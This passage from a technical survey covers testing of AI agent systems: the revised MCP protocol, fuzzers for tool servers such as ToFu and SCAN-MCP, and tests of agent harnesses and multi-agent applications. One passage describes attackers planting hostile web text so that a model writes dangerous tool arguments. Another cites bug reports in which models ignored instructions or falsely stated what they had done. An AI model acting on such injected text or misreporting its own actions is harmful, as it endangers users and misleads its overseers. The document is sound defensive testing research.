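- several smaller methods, including one for checking that a connection is alive

The revision also moved long-running tasks out of the core protocol into an optional extension. Sessions were already optional, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, but servers that used them now have to track conversations another way.

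Applications can still have state. In the maintainers' post on the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a shopping basket. The model calls a tool that creates a basket, the server returns an ID, and the model includes that ID as an ordinary argument when it adds an item. The server can still store the basket, but the link between the two calls now passes through the model. The main changes are:

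| Information | Before the revision | Since the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version and client capabilities | Exchanged once, in the handshake | Included in every request |
| Which earlier calls a new call belongs to | A session ID in a header | An ID that the model copies into the tool's arguments |
| Progress of a call that needs more input | An open connection | A value that the client returns with its answer |

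The last row shows a loop in MCP similar to A2A's. If the booking server needs the traveller to confirm a price, it ends its reply with a request for input. The client then repeats the original call with her answer attached.

Most of this makes it easier to test a server on its own. The test driver can send a tool call without a handshake, and any copy of the server can answer it. If a server keeps no state of its own, one saved request may be enough to reproduce a failure. Servers should also list their tools in a consistent order, which makes repeated runs easier to compare. Requests over HTTP must now name the method and the tool in their headers, and a server must reject a request if the headers and body don't match, which gives testers a simple oracle.

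Sequences still matter when a tool depends on an earlier call. The schema for adding an item to a basket may describe the ID only as a string, so a fuzzer that fills it with random text will get an error every time. The fuzzer has to take the ID from an earlier reply, much as Fandango takes the port number for an FTP data connection. Lost connections also need testing. Because a client can no longer resume a broken stream, it has to send the request again under a new request ID. If the first request had already booked a flight and the tool cannot recognise the repeat, the second could book another seat.

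Testing the whole agent may have become harder because the model now copies the session ID into each request. Ordinary code used to attach the ID, and the model could not change it. Suppose the traveller has an outbound and a return booking, each with its own ID, and asks for a window seat on the way home. If the model copies the outbound ID, the server reserves a window seat on the outbound flight, and the call succeeds because both IDs are valid.

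In their announcement of the final version, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) report that these IDs work better than hidden session state because they are visible to the model, which can pass them from one tool to another. They do not report how often models copy the wrong ID. A test driver that calls the server directly can copy every ID exactly, so if the server then reserves the wrong seat, the fault is in the server. In a test that goes through the agent, the tester also has to check which ID the model sent.

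## Fuzzing tool servers without a model in the loop

A test driver that calls an MCP server directly needs no language model during the test. It can make thousands of calls in the time an agent takes to complete a few bookings. The tester still needs an oracle, and counting errors works badly as one.

MCP Server Fuzzer, an open-source tool, generates calls from schemas and doesn't measure coverage. Its *MCP Server Fuzz Results & Fuzzer Testing Guide* lists "vulnerabilities" in seven of the 26 tools on a browser-automation server because those tools raised exceptions. Many of these exceptions were correct rejections of bad input, such as an unknown image format, and the guide itself praises the server's input validation. On a chart-drawing server, the guide counts 49 of 50 runs as vulnerabilities because they raised exceptions, though most of the errors it describes are rejections of malformed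 data. Treating exceptions as vulnerabilities gives a server that checks its inputs strictly a worse result than one that accepts anything.

ToFu, which Ananto and colleagues released in October 2026, instead treats an error as the right response to a dangerous input. It looks for calls that succeed when they should have failed.

### Checks derived from tool descriptions

A schema may define two arguments as strings even though one is a web address and the other a file name. The tool's description usually explains the difference, because a model needs to know it to use the tool. ToFu uses this description to decide what to test.

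Suppose a server for personal notes has a tool that reads one note, and describes the tool's only argument as the path of a file in the notes folder. ToFu would test it in five steps:

1. It extracts the tool's name, description and input schema.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the study, selects relevant security checks from a library of 74. Here it should pick the check for path traversal, a fault that lets a caller reach files outside the permitted folder.
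3. The model writes about 11 seeds, mostly by adapting hostile values from a stored collection to the tool's schema.
4. The test driver varies the arguments and calls the tool. It uses Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer for Python.
5. ToFu records what happens during each call, and the selected checks decide whether the tool broke a rule.

Ananto and colleagues define a check as four parts:

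*S* = ⟨*A*, *G*, *O*, *I*⟩

For the notes tool, *A* restricts the check to arguments that hold file paths, *G* supplies paths that lead outside the folder, *O* requires every opened file to be inside that folder, and *I* makes ToFu record which files the tool opens. Most of the checks correspond to entries in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

In Python servers, ToFu can observe the tool from inside. It attaches 21 recorders to the functions that open files, start processes, contact the network and so on. If the notes tool opens a file elsewhere on the disk, ToFu has direct evidence of the fault. JavaScript servers run as separate processes without these recorders, so for them ToFu mostly relies on a simpler rule:

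violation = *V*(*x*) ∧ ¬*Reject*(*T*(*x*))

*V*(*x*) means that the input *x* breaks the security rule, and *Reject* means that the tool *T* refused it. A tool therefore counts as faulty if it reports success after receiving a forbidden path. Reported success is weaker evidence than direct observation because the tool might have ignored the dangerous part of the path. ToFu directly observed an unsafe operation or hostile text in the output for 326 of the study's 508 candidate bugs, and inferred the other 182 from reported success.

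ToFu tests only how a tool handles the calls that reach it, and it assumes those calls match the tool's schema. Real servers may also receive messages that break the protocol's own rules, because the official software kits don't enforce every rule. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) confirmed 13 unenforced rules in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit.

### The model's limited role

The model selects checks and writes seeds before fuzzing starts, and is not used during fuzzing. One reason is speed, since ToFu makes about 45 calls a second, or 2,700 in the minute it spends on each tool. If a model took three seconds to judge each result, one tool would take more than two hours. A fixed check also gives the same verdict on the same evidence, and a reviewer can see which rule the tool broke. Selecting the checks is the step that requires understanding language, because the notes tool's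 restriction to one folder appears only in its description.

However, the model influences some verdicts in advance. When it selects a check that relies on *V* and *Reject*, it also specifies whether the tool should refuse a flagged input, accept it, or return a harmless fallback such as an empty list. ToFu raises a false alarm if the model wrongly specifies refusal, and reports nothing if it wrongly specifies acceptance.

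The model can also choose the wrong check. For a WordPress server written in JavaScript, it picked a network check that works only on Python servers, so ToFu missed five real bugs.

### From 13,875 records to 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues started from a public dataset of MCP projects and kept those that they could run:

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Records in the dataset | 13,875 |
| Distinct, active server projects with at least ten GitHub stars | 2,222 |
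| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| Offer at least one tool that the researchers could extract | 1,404 |
| Install and list their tools | 482 |
| Execute at least one tool call | 417 |
| Return at least one successful result | 273 |

Many servers dropped out near the end because they needed a password or an external service, or crashed at startup. The remaining 273 therefore underrepresent servers that connect to private accounts and commercial systems. A flight-booking server, for example, would probably have been excluded.

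ToFu also could not execute some tools on the remaining servers. The 273 servers offer 3,405 tools, but a typical full run executed about 1,500 of them. On a server for Google's office software, only one tool worked without a Google account. ToFu found no bugs there, but that is weak evidence that the server is secure.

Four servers affected the host machine during fuzzing. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it didn't own. Ananto and colleagues therefore recommend running tool fuzzers in a sandbox.

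### 253 bugs and their severity

ToFu flagged 508 candidate bugs on 147 servers. The researchers tried to reproduce each one and read the code to see what each server's tools were meant to do. They rejected 103 candidates, so about 80% described real faults. Removing 152 duplicates left 253 bugs on 118 servers.

| Type | Bugs | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns hostile text without making it safe to display |
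| Path traversal | 64 | Reads or writes files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Lets a caller insert false entries into a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Connects to a network address that should be off limits |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Reads a sensitive file and sends its contents elsewhere |
| Command injection | 3 | Lets an argument change the command that the server runs |
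| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Fails to clean up after a call |

Looking only for crashes would have missed nearly all of these bugs. In one full run, the check for crashes and uncaught exceptions flagged only one tool.

Of the 253 bugs, 173 (68%) are reflected output or log injection, which are often minor, so the total can overstate the danger. Unescaped text can do harm if a browser renders it, but many tools that store or format text return it by design. Ananto and colleagues class log injection as low impact when the log is only for debugging, but they don't report how many of the 253 bugs are low impact. The 79 path traversal, request forgery, exfiltration and command injection bugs are a better guide to serious risk, though path traversal matters less if the tool is meant to access the whole disk.

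*Hunt Them All*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, found a different mix of vulnerabilities. Oliveira and Fiser used a language model to read the code of about 19,000 server projects and flag 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. After a second pass removed obvious mistakes, they drew a random sample of 2,287. Another model kept 438 of these, and manual review confirmed 93. SQL injection, in which an argument alters a database query, was the most common type at 26%, followed by remote code execution and path traversal. ToFu confirmed no SQL injection, perhaps because servers that need a database rarely ran in its test environment.

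The two studies also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Oliveira and Fiser dismissed 56% of the 438 cases as irrelevant in context. Some of these were in servers that run on the user's own machine, where anyone able to send a call directly would already have more access than the bug provides. All of ToFu's servers ran locally, but Ananto and colleagues still count their bugs because an attacker without direct access could use hostile text on a web page to get the model to write the dangerous argument. Oliveira and Fiser accept that some dismissed cases could be exploitable, and describe a similar route through a malicious model. The studies therefore disagree mostly about how likely such an attack is, which neither measures.

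### Comparison with five other analysers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers, of which ToFu flagged 118. For each analyser, the last column below gives the number of servers that both it and ToFu would flag if the two flagged servers independently.

| Analyser | What it reports | Servers flagged | Shared with ToFu | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A model's verdict on each tool | 119 | 71 | 51 |
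| CodeQL | Risky patterns in source code | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| ToolFuzz | Errors and wrong answers when an agent uses a tool | 92 | 56 | 40 |
| VIPER-MCP | Routes from an argument to a dangerous operation | 48 | 36 | 21 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Suspicious descriptions, or code that doesn't match them | 46 | 23 | 20 |

The overlaps are only slightly larger than chance would produce, and for the Cisco scanner the difference is negligible. Part of the excess may arise simply because a server with many tools gives every analyser more to flag. At least one of the five analysers flagged 110 of the 118 servers that ToFu flagged, and 88 that it did not.

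The counts differ mainly because the analysers look for different things. CodeQL raised 59 alerts on the server for Google's office software, where ToFu could barely run anything. Most CodeQL alerts on the servers the researchers examined concerned problems unrelated to tool arguments, such as disabled certificate checks, which are worth fixing but which a caller can't necessarily exploit. Some of the Cisco scanner's rules look for words in a tool's description that suggest a powerful function, whether or not the tool checks its inputs.

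Whether a call counts as an exploit also depends on the tool's purpose. One server offers a tool that runs scripts on a Mac. VIPER-MCP's agent used it to run a script that read a system file, and its judge counted this as an exploit. ToFu called the same tool successfully more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because the tool is meant to run scripts. ToFu's result seems right for the tool itself, although a user might still not want an agent to have such a tool.

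The comparison favours ToFu in two ways. Its count includes only bugs that survived manual review, which cleared 29 of the 147 servers ToFu first flagged, while the other counts are largely unreviewed. The sample also contains only servers that ToFu could run. CodeQL doesn't need to run a server, so it could have analysed many of the excluded servers. Ananto and colleagues avoid ranking the analysers.

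Other studies confirm that raw scanner counts mean little. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners label 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but that fewer than half of the sampled alerts were correct. Oliveira and Fiser estimate about 770 vulnerabilities by multiplying the confirmed share of sampled alerts, 4.1%, by 19,000 projects. But that percentage applies to alerts, and about 15,000 alerts remained after the second pass, so the estimate should be nearer 600.

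### Removing components and running longer

To find out which parts of ToFu matter, Ananto and colleagues removed them one at a time. They didn't review these results by hand, so the table gives candidate bugs:

| Configuration | Candidates | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, mean of three runs | 430 | |
| Standard seeds instead of the model's | 396 | −8% |
| No selection of checks by the model | 311 | −28% |
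| No model at all | 293 | −32% |
| No seeds | 244 | −43% |

Without a model, ToFu keeps about two thirds of its candidates but loses the more serious ones. Path traversal candidates fall from about 100 to none, and 289 of the remaining 293 candidates are reflected output or log injection. The checks for those two types run on every tool, regardless of what the model selects.

Running all 74 checks on every tool is not a good substitute. It more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. It did find 13 real bugs that the normal configuration had missed, including the five on the WordPress server.

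None of the tests switched off coverage guidance, so it is unclear whether guidance helps ToFu or whether random changes to good seeds would have found the same bugs. Many tools may be too simple for guidance to help much. In the longer runs, 73% of tools reached at least 90% of their final coverage within the first minute.

Those longer runs fuzzed 34 of the servers for 24 hours each and found 22 of the 253 confirmed bugs. Of these 22, 80% appeared within a minute, and the last appeared 70 minutes into a tool's fuzzing. An extra hour or so on each of the other 239 servers might therefore have found a few dozen more.

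Repeating a short run could also help. The three full runs found 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. So about a fifth of what a one-minute run finds depends on chance, and a second short run might have found some of the 22 late bugs.

Extra time doesn't help if the fuzzer never gets past a tool's first checks. About 63% of the servers that only the other analysers flagged failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before the tool's main code ran. Ananto and colleagues suggest supplying seeds with valid identifiers to reach some of that code.

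### Calls that depend on earlier calls

ToFu tests one call at a time. In the shopping-basket example, it would never create a basket first, so the server would probably reject every attempt to add an item. Each rejection would look like correct behaviour, and any bug in the code for adding items would stay hidden.

Ananto and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave sequences of calls to future work. They suggest linking tools whose outputs supply other tools' arguments, then varying the arguments and the order of the calls. They also leave out multi-agent systems, where one agent may pass a tool's result to another. For these, they propose fuzzing the messages between agents as well as the tool calls, with the same checks at each tool.

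*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) studies links between tools on 10,121 MCP servers. Its system, SCAN-MCP, reads the servers' source code and doesn't fuzz them. It builds a graph for each server, with tools as nodes. For every ordered pair of tools, a language model decides whether the first could produce something the second uses, such as a file or a database record, or create a condition the second needs. Ordinary code analysis would miss these links because neither tool calls the other. The agent or user connects them by choosing the order of the calls.

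SCAN-MCP then searches the graph for chains of two to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in an operation that could do damage. For each chain that passes its filters, a model proposes a sequence of calls and predicts a visible effect. Unlike ToFu, SCAN-MCP doesn't test the prediction itself. The researchers did so by hand, in isolated virtual machines, for a sample of 100 servers:

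| | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Single tools | 130 | 105 |
| Chains of tools | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 150 | 124 |

They also tried to reproduce each of the 19 confirmed chains by calling only its last tool from the same starting conditions, and failed every time. These faults depended on the earlier calls, so a fuzzer that makes single calls from a clean start would probably have missed them all. In one chain, a tool that writes files undermined a restriction in a tool that runs commands. In another chain, a group of browser tools exposed a local file. The vendor of the browser server at first considered that report out of scope, but fixed the fault about two weeks later.

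Across all 10,121 servers, SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 31% of them about chains. The 83% confirmation rate from the sample may not hold for this larger set, because the sample had fewer reports per server (1.5 versus 2.7) and a smaller share of them were about chains (13% versus 31%). Servers with 50 or more tools account for 31% of all chain reports, but none of the chain reports in the sample. Without the filters, the researchers confirmed 168 faults in the sample instead of 124, but had to check 519 reports.

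This study also ran Cisco's scanner, which produced two reports on the 100 servers, both wrong. In the ToFu study, it flagged 46 of 273 servers. The scanner's counts can vary widely with its configuration. Zha and colleagues ran only the part that compares code with descriptions, while Ananto and colleagues also ran the rules that search for words, which alone flagged 29 servers.

A fuzzer could use a graph like SCAN-MCP's to choose which sequences to try. A server with ten tools has 5,850 possible chains of two to four different tools. At one minute each, testing them all would take about four days. In the sample, the model accepted about 21% of the links it evaluated. If links were spread evenly at that rate, only about 100 chains would remain, and testing them would take less than two hours.

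Neither project has built such a fuzzer. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) runs chains of tools, but it triggers them by prompting an agent, which keeps a model in the loop. SCAN-MCP's graphs also each cover only one server. In the flight example, the assistant and the travel agency's agent may each use several servers, and a harmful chain could begin on one and end on another.

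## Testing the code that reads a model's output

ToFu and SCAN-MCP look for faults in tools, but the harness code that reads the model's output can also be faulty. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studied 3,037 bug reports from two open-source coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two open-source frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of the reports, the bug appeared only when the model produced a particular kind of output and the harness handled it badly.

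In 62 of these, the trigger was a tool call with unexpected arguments, and the result depended on the harness. LangChain crashed in 11 of its 12 cases. Gemini-CLI, which often returns the error to the model so that the model can try again, got stuck in a retry loop in 13 of its 29. In another 49 reports, the output didn't match the format that the parser expected. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes a LangChain case in which a model sent a tool call in several pieces and the framework couldn't join them because the later pieces lacked the tool's name and ID.

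A tester can study such faults without running a model. The tester writes a reply in advance, gives it to the harness as if a model had produced it, and checks what the harness does. Developers call this kind of stand-in for the model a mock.

### Code that depends on the model

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (October 2026), Xiong, Ge and colleagues measured how thoroughly the developers of ten popular agents test this part of the harness. They included every harness statement whose data or control flow depends on a model's output:

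*D* = {*h* ∈ *H* : *s* → *h* for some *s* ∈ *S*}

*H* is the set of statements in the harness and *S* the set of statements that call a model. The arrow means that *h* depends on *s*, either directly or through other statements. A simplified harness for the flight-booking agent contains both kinds of dependence:

```python
log = open_log()
reply = model.complete(messages)
for call in reply.tool_calls:
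    if call.name not in TOOLS:
        results.append("Unknown tool")
        continue
    args = json.loads(call.arguments)
    results.append(TOOLS[call.name](**args))
```

The first line doesn't depend on the model, and the second calls it. The line that sets `args` depends on the model's data, because it decodes text the model wrote. The line that records "Unknown tool" uses none of the model's text, but it runs only if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, so its control flow depends on the model.

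The researchers' analysis tool finds this code in a real agent by starting at each model call and following the output through assignments, function arguments and return values until it finds no more dependent statements. On average, the model-dependent code makes up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches.

### Coverage and mutation score

The agents' existing tests run 44.27% of the model-dependent lines and 41.18% of the branches on average. These figures measure only how much of the code the tests run, so the researchers also calculated a mutation score, which measures how well the tests detect faults. A program makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each one. The mutation score is the percentage of changes that cause a previously passing test to fail.

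For example, the program might replace `continue` with `break` in the harness above, so that after an unknown tool the harness skips all the remaining tool calls instead of moving on to the next one. If the model's reply contains a call to an unknown tool and then a flight booking, the altered harness never makes the booking. A test whose mocked reply contains only the unknown tool would run the altered line and still pass, because there are no later calls to skip.

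The average mutation score was 33.60%. About 38% of the changes were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that the tests ran without noticing any difference. The results for the ten agents vary widely:

| Agent | Purpose | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
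| OpenClaw | General | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| Aider | Coding | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
| Browser Use | Web browsing | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| PR-Agent | Code review | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
| GPT Researcher | Research | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | Data science | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |

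The number of tests doesn't explain all of the variation in coverage. Roo Code is almost the same size as Kimi Code and has nearly as many tests, but those tests cover far fewer of the model-dependent lines.

Developers don't test this code much less than their other code, although Xiong and colleagues may be right that it gets too little attention for its importance. Across whole projects, tests cover 49.48% of lines and 36.84% of branches, and they cover a slightly higher share of the branches that depend on a model. Most of these agents are thinly tested overall. The same seems to be true beyond these ten. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agents and found few tests for boundary cases or for failures that involve several tool calls.

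### The decisions that tests miss

Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 conditions, such as the `if` in the code above, and checked whether the tests had exercised each possible outcome. The tests exercised every outcome for 26% of the conditions, some outcomes for 25% and none for 50%.

Tests fully covered 63 of the 165 conditions that handle tool calls, the highest share for any purpose. This is probably because developers can use a tool's schema to write valid calls and vary them. Tests fully covered only 14 of the 98 conditions that direct the course of the agent's work, and 9 of the 51 that deal with recovery from errors. They left 60% of the conditions that examine free text written by the model completely untested.

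Recovery code is hard to test because the test has to recreate everything that led up to the error. Suppose a developer wants to know what the travel agency's agent does after the booking server rejects a date. The test needs a mocked reply with a tool call, an error that the harness can match to that call, and a second mocked reply that responds to the error. All three must have the structure the harness requires and appear in the right order. If the error carries the wrong call ID, the harness may reject it before the recovery code runs.

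Real agents depend on the same rules. Chen and colleagues describe a Gemini-CLI report in which the number of tool calls in the conversation didn't match the number of results. The model's provider then rejected every later request in that session.

A mock can also be wrong without causing an error. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a benchmark of mocks written by language models and coding agents, reports that the agents produced more tests that run, but that a test can pass even when its mock behaves differently from the component it replaces.

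Xiong and colleagues credit Kimi Code's high scores to shared helper code that builds valid model replies, scripts whole conversations and imitates the provider's server. A developer can test a new case by changing one detail and reusing the helpers for the rest. OpenClaw also has many mocks, but they are organised less systematically, so developers often have to assemble the setup for each test themselves. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because OpenClaw has about five times as much code as Kimi Code and still has the third-highest mutation score of the ten.

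### HarnessTester

If creating valid setups is the main obstacle, a test generator that accounts for the rules between components should do better than one that doesn't. Xiong and colleagues built such a generator, HarnessTester. It repeatedly picks model-dependent code that no test has run and prompts a language model to write a test that reaches it. General-purpose generators work similarly, but HarnessTester also instructs the model to follow the rules, for instance by giving mocked replies the same structure as real ones, and provides a search tool for looking up the definition of any class or function the test has to use or imitate.

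The researchers ran HarnessTester on each of the ten agents for two hours, along with two general-purpose generators for the agent's programming language. All of them used GPT-5-mini. HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25. The best competitor for each agent raised them by about 15 and 14 points. HarnessTester's gain in mutation score was 70% larger.

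Without the two additions, HarnessTester raised line coverage by only about 13 points, so the additions seem to account for its entire advantage. But the gains were uneven. On OpenClaw, which has 851,000 lines of code, the mutation score rose by only 0.39 points.

A second experiment used 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. The researchers told each generator which function or class contained the bug, but not what was wrong. A test counted as finding the bug if it failed on the old version and passed on the repaired one, and if manual review confirmed that it had failed for the right reason. HarnessTester found 43 of the bugs (17%), or 15 without its two additions. The general-purpose generators found two.

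The researchers then ran it on recent versions of the agents, choosing 100 functions from each codebase, and inspected every failure by hand. They found 122 bugs, 88 of which were previously unknown. They could not report the 11 new bugs in Roo Code because its repository had closed. Developers have confirmed 69 of the other 77. The study does not give the number of false alarms, so it is hard to estimate how much work the inspection took.

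One of the confirmed bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. When it saves a record of its actions, it is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with a label. It did so for text in a list but not for text in a list inside another list, so some secrets remained in the saved file. Nothing crashed, and the saved file was well formed. To find the bug, the test had to build a valid action, place it in a valid model output and then in a valid history, save the history, and search the file for the secret.

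### LogicHunter and its judging agent

The Browser Use test has a clear oracle, since a secret should never appear in the file. In other cases, the model that writes a test may be wrong about what the code should do. HarnessTester relies on people to catch such mistakes. In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave much of this work to a second model. They released their fuzzer in July 2026 and tested it on three frameworks, LangChain, CrewAI and LlamaIndex.

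LogicHunter tries to generate valid but extreme inputs. For each function, it collects the declared types, the schema, the documentation and examples of the function's use in real projects. A model-based agent uses these to write a short script, and a second agent repairs the script if it fails. A third agent writes variations that match the declared types but use boundary values or an unusual order of steps. It also adds assertions about what should happen, because most of the faults don't raise an error.

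One generated test added the same fact to a LlamaIndex database twice and asserted that the database would contain it once. The assertion failed because the code stored each fact as a list but searched for duplicates as a tuple, and Python never treats a list and a tuple as equal.

LogicHunter kept 3,259 failures from about 40,000 generated tests after removing duplicates and obvious errors in the tests themselves. A judging agent then investigates each failure. It can read the framework's source code, search the documentation and run its own code. For the duplicate fact, it found the comparison in the source code, then ran code to confirm its explanation. By default, the agent must investigate for five rounds before reaching a verdict. It then assigns the failure to one of six categories, three of which count as bugs: internal errors, behaviour that contradicts the documentation, and corrupted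 data. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four independent sessions of the agent all classify the failure as one.

Long and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 failures that two developers had labelled by hand. Only 28 were genuine bugs. The table compares the agent with versions that have some parts removed, and with passive judges, which are models given the test and its error message but no way to investigate further.

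| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Passive judge, GPT-5-mini | 12.40% | 94.64% |
| Passive judge, GPT-5.2 | 29.27% | 59.29% |
| Judging agent, GPT-5-mini | 91.17% | 72.14% |
| Judging agent without the four-session rule | 66.67% | 85.71% |
| Judging agent without its investigation tools | 90.91% | 35.71% |

In a typical run, the agent found 20 real bugs, missed eight, and raised two false alarms. The passive judge with the highest precision, GPT-5.2, found about 17 real bugs but raised about 40 false alarms.

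The last two rows suggest that the four-session rule does much to prevent false alarms, while the tools mainly help the agent recognise real bugs. The passive judges did not have to reach the same agreement, so the gap between 91% and 29% probably overstates the benefit of gathering evidence. The agent's caution also led it to miss more real bugs. On a separate set of 31 bugs that developers had fixed, it recognised 61%, compared with 70% for the passive GPT-5.2 judge. Some of those bugs need an external service or several steps to reproduce, so the agent could not confirm them.

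LogicHunter found 40 new bugs, 32 of which raised no error. Developers have confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Four other test generators reported no bugs in the same frameworks, only partly because their oracles were weak. When the researchers examined 506 of those generators' failures with the judging agent and by hand, they found one real bug, so the quality of the inputs matters as well as the quality of the oracle.

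Only four of the 40 bugs were in code that parses tool calls or other model output. Another 14 were in the code that connects a framework to models and external services, and the rest were in areas such as memory and configuration. LogicHunter's results are therefore stronger evidence about agent frameworks in general than about how they handle messages.

### Replies written in advance

Tests with mocked model replies can show that a harness drops a tool call, crashes on an unusual format or saves a secret it should have removed. They are also repeatable, which helps when a model triggers a fault only occasionally. Chen and colleagues suggest saving the output that exposed a bug and replaying it to test the repair. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a framework for such tests that combines mocked replies with recorded traces and automatic checks.

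A mocked reply can't show how a model would interpret a message, because the tester writes the reply. In the flight-booking example, a tester could mock a tool call with the date 03/04/2027 and check that the harness passes it to the booking tool unchanged. The test would pass with either that date or 04/03/2027, the date the traveller meant. No model reads her request in either case, so the test can't show which date a model would choose.

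This limit affects many of the bugs that Chen and colleagues studied. In 67 reports the model ignored an instruction, and in 20 it made a false statement about what it had done or observed. The output was usually well formed, and 72 of these 87 bugs gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Developers merged a repair to the harness for only 12 of them and blamed the model for 27. For the 62 bugs with unexpected tool arguments, they repaired the harness in 22 cases and blamed the model in 5.

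Few developers test the model or its prompts directly. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, classified samples of tests from 39 frameworks and 439 applications. About 5% of the tests targeted the model and about 1% the prompts, while 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests targeted tools, parsers and similar components. Hasan and colleagues warn that a prompt can stop working when a provider updates its model. A test with a mocked reply would still pass after such an update, because the mocked reply doesn't change.

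## Coverage-guided fuzzing of whole multi-agent applications

A tester has to run the application with a real model in it to learn how the model interprets a message. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer that does this for applications in which several model-based agents work together. The fuzzer follows the usual coverage-guided loop, but uses language models to write the specification, measure coverage and determine whether each run failed.

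ShortsMaker, one of the tested applications, uses four agents to turn a user's description into a short video. A script writer writes the script, a voice actor and a graphic designer both work from it, and a director combines the results and should then end the workflow. However, the developer chose a communication setting that stops any agent from speaking twice in a row. The director has just spoken to produce the video, so it can't send the closing message, and the workflow gets stuck in a loop.

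### A specification drawn from source code

A2ABreak could start from a published specification. Small applications like ShortsMaker rarely have one, and their developers scatter the intended behaviour across prompts, agent descriptions, comments and configuration files. FLARE gives this material to a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main experiment, along with an explanation of how the underlying framework works. All the applications in the study use AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building multi-agent systems. The model writes a specification with four parts:

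- how the agents depend on one another, and in what order they may speak
- how the conversation should end
- each agent's tasks, with their inputs and outputs
- the tools that each agent calls, with their parameters

For ShortsMaker's director, the part about tasks amounts to this:

```
task 1:  make the video by calling an external service
         once the images and audio are ready
task 2:  end the workflow
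         once the video exists
```

Two of the researchers independently checked all 64 parts, four for each of 16 applications, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 61 correct. The other three involved ambiguous settings in applications where the agents converse freely.

FLARE derives its specification from the program under test, so it can only find places where the program departs from its own prompts and settings. It can detect the ShortsMaker bug because the director's prompt and the communication setting conflict. If a prompt described the wrong behavior, the specification would include the same mistake.

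### What changes between runs

Each of FLARE's seeds has three components:

seed = (*I*, *C*, *S*)

*I* is the task the user gives the application, *C* is the agents' model configuration, and *S* is the order in which the program initially lists the agents. A model writes the starting tasks from the application's documentation, and one extra seed has an empty input.

In each round, FLARE picks a seed and makes one variant of it. To change *C*, it picks an agent at random and alters its temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), switches it to a model from another family, or does both. It can also leave *C* unchanged. To change *S*, it shuffles the list of agents, but only if the application lets them converse freely. In that case a model picks each speaker from the list, so the list's order can affect who speaks. In an application with a fixed speaking order, shuffling would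 break the intended logic.

If the run increases coverage, FLARE raises the odds of choosing the same seed and the same kind of change again. Otherwise it lowers them.

FLARE never varies the task within a seed, because a different task could make the specification wrong. The paper's introduction lists the user's input among the things that FLARE mutates, but the method section rules this out. *Testing and Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems for Robust Code Generation* (2025) uses a fuzzer that rewords the task without changing its meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. That study came out about six months before FLARE, so Hui and colleagues are wrong to think theirs is the first automated testing method for multi-agent systems, though FLARE covers a wider range of applications.

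FLARE also doesn't alter messages the way AFLNet changes the requests a server receives; the application produces every message after the task. A run can therefore show how a different model behaves as the director, but it doesn't test how the director handles a malformed or missing message from the voice actor. The study also doesn't test MCP or A2A as protocols.

Suppose a tester used FLARE on the flight booking. FLARE would keep the request for 03/04/2027 fixed and swap the model in the agency's agent. One model might book 4 March and another 3 April, which would strongly suggest that the request is ambiguous. But FLARE checks each run separately against the specification, which doesn't contain the date the traveller meant.

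### Two coverage measures

Before fuzzing starts, a model lists the possible behaviours of the application in two ways, and FLARE has a coverage measure for each.

Inter-agent coverage concerns the order in which agents speak. The model lists every order that the application's rules and the agents' dependencies allow. If *P* is the set of these legal paths, then:

inter-agent coverage = (paths in *P* that occurred in some run) / (all paths in *P*)

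Four agents can speak once each in 24 different orders, but in ShortsMaker the script writer has to come first and the director last. The number of legal paths then depends on the communication setting:

| Setting | Legal paths | Coverage after one legal run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | script, voice, graphics, director | 100% |
| Free conversation | script, voice, graphics, director; script, graphics, voice, director | 50% |

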